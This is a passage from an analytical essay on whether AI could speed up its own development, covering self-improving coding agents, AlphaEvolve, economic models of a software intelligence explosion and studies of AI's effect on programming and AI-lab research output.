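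The gains also came early. In one ELITE run, the first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60% to 81.7%, and four more over the remaining rounds added only 5 points. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 and a scaffold that people had already developed improved more steadily, but only by seven tasks in total. It solved 43 of the 60 tasks at the start, 44 after the first accepted change, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth.

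The cost of running these loops has fallen sharply. Ren and colleagues spent about $45 on each DGM run with DeepSeek, compared with $22,000 for the original. Their runs were smaller, with about 25 modifications instead of 80, but most of the saving must have come from other companies' cheaper models, a component that the loop could not change.

These agents may be limited by the human-designed procedure that suggests changes as well as by the model. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite most of that procedure too. The agents added a lasting memory and records of which changes had worked. Procedures they developed while learning to review papers and design rewards for robots later helped them build agents for grading mathematics. On coding, however, the gains were only about as large as the DGM's, and the researchers say they have not yet shown self-accelerating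 improvement.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent with a fixed model will eventually reach a ceiling, but that changes to its scaffold can keep extending what it can do until then. In the paper's tests of 30 agents from one model family, most agents failed on 23 of 55 tasks, which suggests that agents built on related models share many weaknesses. The paper also finds that each round of revision on a public coding benchmark gains less than the one before. This is consistent with a ceiling, but the remaining tasks are also the hardest, so progress might slow even without one.

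### AlphaEvolve and a 1% saving in training time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar loop to code that Google uses every day, including the code that trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so its improvements can eventually reach the model it uses.

An engineer marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies an automatic test. Gemini suggests edits, the test scores the results, and a database stores the programs for Gemini to build on. The method works only where a computer can score the answer, which excludes most laboratory experiments.

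One target was a kernel, a small program that multiplies large tables of numbers on Google's chips. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into pieces. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that this made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same figures.

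From these two numbers we can work out how much of the training time the kernel had been taking. If it runs 1.23 times as fast, it needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If its share of training time was *f*, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053.$$

The kernel therefore took about 5.3% of training time, or about 4.3% if "23% faster" means that it takes 23% less time. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. By Amdahl's law, if the share was 5.3%, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. It would take 69 further savings of 1% to halve the training time.

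AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and the new rule wastes less of this capacity. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. That is worth a lot to a company of Google's size, but using the same rule for longer will not increase the percentage recovered.

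Optimising the kernel took days, where engineers would have needed months (weeks, according to the announcement). But the faster kernel does not improve AlphaEvolve until Google has trained another model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that one round of this feedback takes months. By contrast, ELITE completed ten rounds with DeepSeek in about five hours, but coding agents like it cannot change the underlying model.

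Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, says that engineers now use the system regularly to design chips. It gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% saving could have been the first of many or one of the easiest. Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far bigger than Google's, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised their own code thoroughly. Google's customers can therefore share in the gains, and the DGM's creators went further by publishing their code.

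### Letting the model change too

An experiment with a fixed model can measure how much one layer of a system improves and how soon the gains fade, but not what would happen if the improved agent also helped to produce a better model. The DGM results suggest that a new model might make further work on the scaffold worthwhile, as on SWE-bench, or make much of the existing scaffold redundant, as on Polyglot. A loop that levels off with one model could therefore start again with the next. Several projects in 2026 have begun to change both the model and the scaffold.

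*SIA* (2026) improves the scaffold until the gains run out, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *HELIX* (2026) describes a fast loop and a slow one. In the fast loop, the model and scaffold respond to each other at every step of a task. The slow loop runs between rounds and uses records of those tasks to update the model and rebuild the scaffolds.

Changing both the model and its scaffold is more promising but also harder. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) points out that a new scaffold changes what the model has to be good at, while a new model changes which scaffolds work. The latest versions of the two may not suit each other, so its system can go back to an older model, or merge several, to fit the current scaffold. This kind of retraining adjusts an existing model. Training a leading model from scratch takes months and far more computing power, so no one can do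 it 80 times in two weeks.

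## An AI developer that can improve only its software

A developer that trains its own models can change much more than a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold can. It owns its algorithms, code and much of its training data, so it can improve the model too, but it cannot quickly get more chips, factories or power. A software-only intelligence explosion is a takeoff that happens despite this limit, because better algorithms, data and code get more and more out of a fixed stock of chips.

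This is the strongest case for a rapid takeoff under limited control, and it has prominent supporters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

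The argument starts with the number of AI researchers a developer could run. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. But even 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

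These automated researchers would then look for better software. If they found a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the same chips could run twice as many researchers. The extra researchers could start work almost immediately, whereas a better chip design would not help until a factory had made the new chips.

### The returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Economists describe the two effects with one equation:

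$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of the software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the software doubles the number of researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

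$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

*r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because each doubling of quality speeds up research enough for the next to take less time. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in three fields by the number of published papers and compared it with how fast each field's software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges are wide, at about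 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation:

1. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
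3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is roughly 370 times better.
4. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, the recent pace. Adding up the shrinking doubling times gives about 17 months.

After that, developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. The calculation assumes that *r* stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

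The figure of 17 months is less secure than the claim that *r* exceeds 1. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number. But the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, *r* would be the same and the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

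AI does not yet do all the research, so it also matters how close the loop is to sustaining itself now. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current figure at around 9%, based on the speed-ups that engineers at AI companies report, and think it is rising. The 15% threshold assumes that *r* is 1, and would fall to about 11% if *r* were 1.39, as in the 17-month calculation.

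In a note about the paper, METR (2026) lists several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far to trust the estimates of r

Diminishing returns are the oldest objection to an intelligence explosion. An *r* above 1 would answer it, but an estimate of *r* is only as reliable as its data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections used in the transformer, which owe much to work on computer vision.

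They also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The growth rates of these inputs give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold instead of well above it. This measure has the opposite gap, because it omits the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

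A more serious problem is that chips became much more plentiful during this progress. Some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so part of the apparent software progress may have come from having more chips. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. At that rate, software efficiency would improve by about 9% a year, and *r* would be around 0.1. This is an extreme reading, since a developer with a fixed supply of chips already has many of them and could still find methods that work well at its present scale. But a developer that cannot add chips should not expect the historical returns to continue unchanged.

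Other omissions make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training, leaving out later training and better tools. They also count researchers without considering their ability. If a brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, making each AI system smarter could help more than running extra copies.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of tests. Automated researchers also run on these chips, which leaves less computing power for their experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

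Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spends about two-thirds of its research budget on computing power and one-third on people. If those shares reflect how much each contributes, adding researchers but not chips yields only a third of the returns. Under this assumption, an *r* of 1.9 becomes about 0.6 and all their other estimates of *r* also fall below 1, so there is no explosion.

The division by three holds only if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is exactly 1. If it is higher, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is lower, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got one estimate above 1 and another below 1 from the same data.

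They collected figures on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, they must find it easy to substitute one for the other. This method gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, high enough that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

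The second specification is based on the idea that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative. The estimated elasticity under this specification is −0.10. Theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, in which case even a fixed group of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

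We cannot tell from the data which answer is right. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what they used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments each company could run stays constant over the whole decade, and they warn that this could make the second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

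The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. This gain is large but happens only once. For the loop to keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn more from the same chips. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes full-scale models more capable with the same amount. If experiments have to keep up with those models to be useful, each one will need as much computing power as before.

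A ceiling might still leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought gives an example in which unlimited automated researchers speed up software progress about 30-fold. In the constant-elasticity formula, this corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 with equal weights on researchers and computing power. At that elasticity, a tenfold speed-up takes about 800 times as much research labour, which is roughly what a developer would get by replacing a few thousand people with 2 million automated researchers. With an elasticity near zero, the same workforce would barely speed up progress.

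### Data that the developer cannot make

A developer controls the data it has already collected but depends on other people to write more. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by having models produce their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research suits the same method, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Biology suits it less well, because answers often come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

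The shortage of data might therefore do little to slow AI research while holding back other abilities. Ord warns that even unlimited computing efficiency might not make a system good at work that no program can score. A developer could then have an explosion in software efficiency and still sell systems that were worse than people at many jobs.

### Tasks that resist automation

The equation for *r* represents research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

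Tadepalli's task-based model instead distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power produces on those tasks, so doing a task better also counts as efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the developer eventually has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the developer spreads the same automated labour over more tasks. An explosion needs the returns to both to exceed 1.

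To measure efficiency gains, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance. The pooled estimate is about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while research staff at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The returns to capability are 3.45, counting only the part of this trend that comes from better software.

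All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, producing an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

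Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. The model also does not specifically account for AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do, which could make an explosion more likely. AI never automates research completely in the model, though the share left to people can shrink towards zero. Even so, the model is a good reply to the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must stop an explosion. In the model, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of those tasks shrinks, and the recent trend looks fast enough.

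### What it costs to depend on outsiders

That reply assumes that a developer can move its researchers to whatever tasks remain. Suppose that research consists of ten equally important tasks with ten people on each, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Tadepalli's formula for research capacity *R* then becomes

$$R = \left[\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{10}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

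where each *x* is the labour on one task compared with its starting level. At first every *x* is 1, so *R* is 1.

AI now takes over nine of the tasks and can supply unlimited labour for them. The terms for those tasks shrink to zero, leaving $R = 10x_{10}$. If all 90 freed researchers join the ten people on the last task, it has ten times its original staff, and research capacity reaches its cap of 100 times the starting level.

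But the last task might belong to an outside organisation, such as a company that supplies expert data or an independent body that has to test each model. The developer cannot reassign that organisation's ten people or send its own staff to do their work, so $x_{10}$ stays at 1 and the cap is 10. AI does the same 90% of the tasks equally well in both cases, but the developer's potential research capacity is nine-tenths lower when it does not control the last task.

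The table also includes a case in which the developer controls half of the last task, and shows the results when AI labour is large but limited.

| Who controls the last 10% of tasks | AI labour worth 100 times the original researchers | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 55 | 100 |
| Half the developer, half outsiders | 16 | 19 |
| Outsiders | 9 | 10 |

Controlling half of the remaining work raises the cap only from 10 to 19. The developer can put 19 times as many people on its own half, but it still has to wait for the other half. It must control nearly all the slow tasks, or outsiders must speed up too, before it can benefit much from reassigning its staff.

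### Long training runs and shrinking rounds

In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about 16 days. Training a leading model currently takes three months or more. Fewer than six training runs of that length fit in 17 months, so if every improvement had to wait for a new model, each run would have to make the software nearly three times better on average.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model with further training or better tools, or by using more efficient training methods to reach the same capability in less time. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

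The delay affects both the speed and the shape of the takeoff. When *r* is above 1, the equation for software progress has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinitely steep. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, that date comes after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Many forecasts use equations of this kind to describe the years before limits slow progress, though nobody expects progress to become infinite.

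Ord shows that the asymptote depends on treating feedback as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Real developers work in rounds, so capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the total gain from successive rounds grows without limit and infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

The second condition is very demanding. Yudkowsky's simulated chip engineers would meet it, because each of their rounds takes half as long as the last. But if the rounds take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. Growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite.

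Ord's result still allows very fast growth. If each round took three months but successive rounds multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, capability would be 64 times higher after nine months and would keep growing faster than any exponential.

An observer could not tell from a few months of data which kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look explosive but might not lead to an asymptote. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

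How much software can improve before progress levels off is even less certain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient after AI automates AI research. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year in effective compute, that equals 6 to 16 years of progress. This range is an input to Forethought's model, so it isn't evidence that software can improve that much.

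### Research that many workers cannot share

Millions of automated researchers would speed up progress only if they could all do something useful at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual equations allow any amount of progress in any length of time, given enough researchers. Yet no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try a change, see what happened and then decide what to try next.

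AI research has similar sequences. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so adding chips does not necessarily make a single run finish sooner, though it does allow more runs at once. Researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work, because two teams that independently write the same paper make no more progress than one.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work on a problem at once. Examples include systems that coordinate teams of AI agents and accurate simulators that let engineers test many changes together. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

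The outcome depends on how fast that technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts are unaffected. If it improves more slowly than that number grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only as fast as AI technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. In that case, an *r* above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

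AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects a large jump in how many can work together, but a workforce that keeps growing could eventually exceed even the new limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

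Almost no one has measured these limits, but an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give groups of AI agents of different sizes the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could then find the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work, and test whether better coordination tools increase it.

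### A three-month lead

Even if all these obstacles turned out to be small, one developer would not necessarily outgrow the others. Suppose two developers follow the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, one three months behind the other, and neither learns from the other. At the old pace, the leader's software is about 1.6 times better than its rival's. By the time the leader's progress has sped up tenfold, its software is about 11 times better. If the rival can copy every improvement a month after the leader makes it, the leader's software is only about 3 times better at that point.

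Software is the component a developer controls best, but it is also the easiest to copy. Rivals can learn from published papers, former employees, or even an announcement, as with OpenAI's o1. Automation could prevent some leaks. As Trammell notes, AI models will presumably not leave a laboratory to found a competitor, and a developer with fewer human researchers has fewer people who could.

A developer that kept its discoveries secret might still want to use discoveries made by others. The estimates of *r* based on published papers describe whole fields, in which universities and companies build on each other's results. If everyone stopped publishing, each developer would have to rediscover results that it could otherwise have read about. Millions of AI workers could perhaps do that, but they would use computing power that could have gone to new research.

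## Programmers, AI companies and scientists who speed up one step of their work

Forecasts of a software takeoff mostly describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. So far AI has taken over some steps, while people and slower processes handle the rest. The effect on the whole process is easiest to see in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most stages between writing code and releasing a product.

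### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

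The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and removed company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use did not change. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

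The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI helped much more with new code than with old, just as electric motors helped new factories more than old ones. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories (project folders) created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by only 12%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

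The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. Reviewers could not keep up, so the company used AI for reviewing too. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards. They approved the rest without comment or did not look at them.

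People commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), not much more than the growth in reviewers would predict. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, the same amount of reviewing would have supported only a 1.7-fold rise in volume. Because the company had about 1.5 times as many active developers, each would have produced only about 13% more, instead of 109% more. Reviewers might have found time for more comments if the company had required them, but most of the doubling in output per developer seems to have depended on relaxing the reviews.

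The company could make that change because it controlled its own reviews. The change did no obvious damage. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, did not rise as a share of all pull requests, and developers who submitted AI-written changes were not especially likely to follow them with bug fixes. But He and colleagues caution that such measures can miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The share of reverts is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weak evidence about whether it declined more slowly.

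People did not get faster at careful reviewing. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume rose. Overall delays fell in 2026 because more of the work skipped these reviews.

Public code from AI developers suggests a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

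### Seventeen times the code and 1.3 times the releases

Pull requests are a middle stage of making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the stages before and after pull requests for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with current apparent non-users because many of them may be using AI privately.

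The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a programmer, and agents that complete whole tasks alone.

| Stage | What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines written | 17.3 times |
| Files | Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
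| Projects | Different repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Packaged versions of a program | 1.3 times |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two studies are consistent, because the business software company set its target for pull requests, where Demirer and colleagues also find a large gain. Nobody measured how much the extra pull requests were worth to the company's customers.

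Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. They collected monthly figures from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, and measured use by downloads or number of ratings. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

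The gain shrinks between writing code and putting it to use, possibly because people still decide what to build, check that the parts work together and approve the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. At that elasticity, if AI output and human effort have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, unlimited AI output raises the total by at most about 26%. Even with 90% of the weight on AI, the total could only slightly more than double.

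This elasticity of 0.25 is much lower than Forethought's likely range of 0.83 to 1 for AI research, but it describes how well code makes up for scarce human effort, while Forethought's figure describes how well research labour makes up for scarce computing power. An AI developer may face both shortages, and software that eased one would not necessarily ease the other.

Some of the extra work is also less valuable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much time it saved them. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of several days. If the display was never worth several days of work, the time saved exaggerates the benefit. Similarly, a programmer may use AI to build an app that hardly anyone wants.

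The true drop could be smaller than the measured drop from 17.3 to 1.3. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, which would exaggerate the gain at the first stage. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each version, which would hide part of the gain at the last stage. These counting problems don't as easily explain the lack of users in the app stores. New apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. In either case, programmers don't directly control how many hours other people spend using apps.

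### How much of AI research AI does

An AI company writes software for its own use, so it doesn't have to wait for the public to download what it writes. But the share of its code that AI writes is still a poor guide to how much faster its research is going.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People therefore remained closely involved in most of the work even though AI was writing most of the code.

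Google DeepMind reports comparable figures in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October with the Argon model, according to a summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but engineers fully delegated only 11.9% of pull requests to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed human input.

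The last column of the table shows how much faster all the work would go, according to Amdahl's law, if the automated share took no time and the rest continued at its old speed.

| Measure of automation | Latest share | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | over 80% | over 5 times |
| Google DeepMind's production code written by AI | over 75% | over 4 times |
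| Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision | 26% | 1.35 times |
| Google DeepMind's fully delegated pull requests | 11.9% | 1.14 times |

These are not estimates of the actual speed-up. The true figure could be higher than the last two rows, because AI also helps with work that it does not complete alone. It could be lower, because engineers probably delegate the easier tasks first, so 26% of the tasks may have taken people much less than 26% of their time. The two companies define their measures differently, so the figures do not show that Anthropic is ahead. Even so, treating the code share as the share of research that AI has automated implies a speed-up several times larger than the supervision figures do.

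Google DeepMind also tried to measure progress directly. It interviewed or surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked an index of 92 tests, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

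In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more optimistic. He told the Financial Times in an interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models (reported in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not describe how the company was doing this, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. He also credited investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no big sudden change.

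Both accounts could be right. Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu had newer results to draw on. AI can also contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Chip engineers came to rely on much better computers, but Moore's law continued at about the same pace because further improvements kept getting harder. Google's progress might similarly have slowed without help from Gemini.

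The October report does not rule out an acceleration either. Over six months, the difference between the two rates adds up to about 0.16 points, which is less than two months of progress at the old rate. With so little data, a real speed-up of 30% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Even so, the October report is better evidence about pace than the November interview, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement separating AI's contribution from the effect of more chips. Google's parent company expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, so more chips are a plausible explanation. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, but this is weak evidence because a company can produce several versions of a model for different uses without improving its best one any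 faster.

Other companies may be further along. METR estimates that AI caused perhaps 80% of an acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the effect was already visible there in late 2025. OpenAI reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code, but running more experiments helps only if researchers learn from the results.

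### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists outside AI companies often have to wait for a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or a patient's recovery. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on conversations with 10 of the company's researchers and engineers, and treats how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

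A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while its research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and test 8. With AI, it thinks of 20 and tests 12. Its backlog now grows by 8 a month instead of 2, even though it runs 50% more tests. To know how much faster the science is going, we would need to count tests and discoveries as well as the backlog.

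Choosing better ideas can make up for some of the shortage of tests. A laboratory that picks the best 12 hypotheses out of 20 may discover more than a laboratory that tests eight out of ten. *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on Google's AI co-scientist team, already saw the constraint moving from running experiments to choosing them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. If AI becomes reliable at this, laboratories could make more discoveries without running experiments any faster. But its predictions would have to be very good before anyone could skip the final test of a drug.

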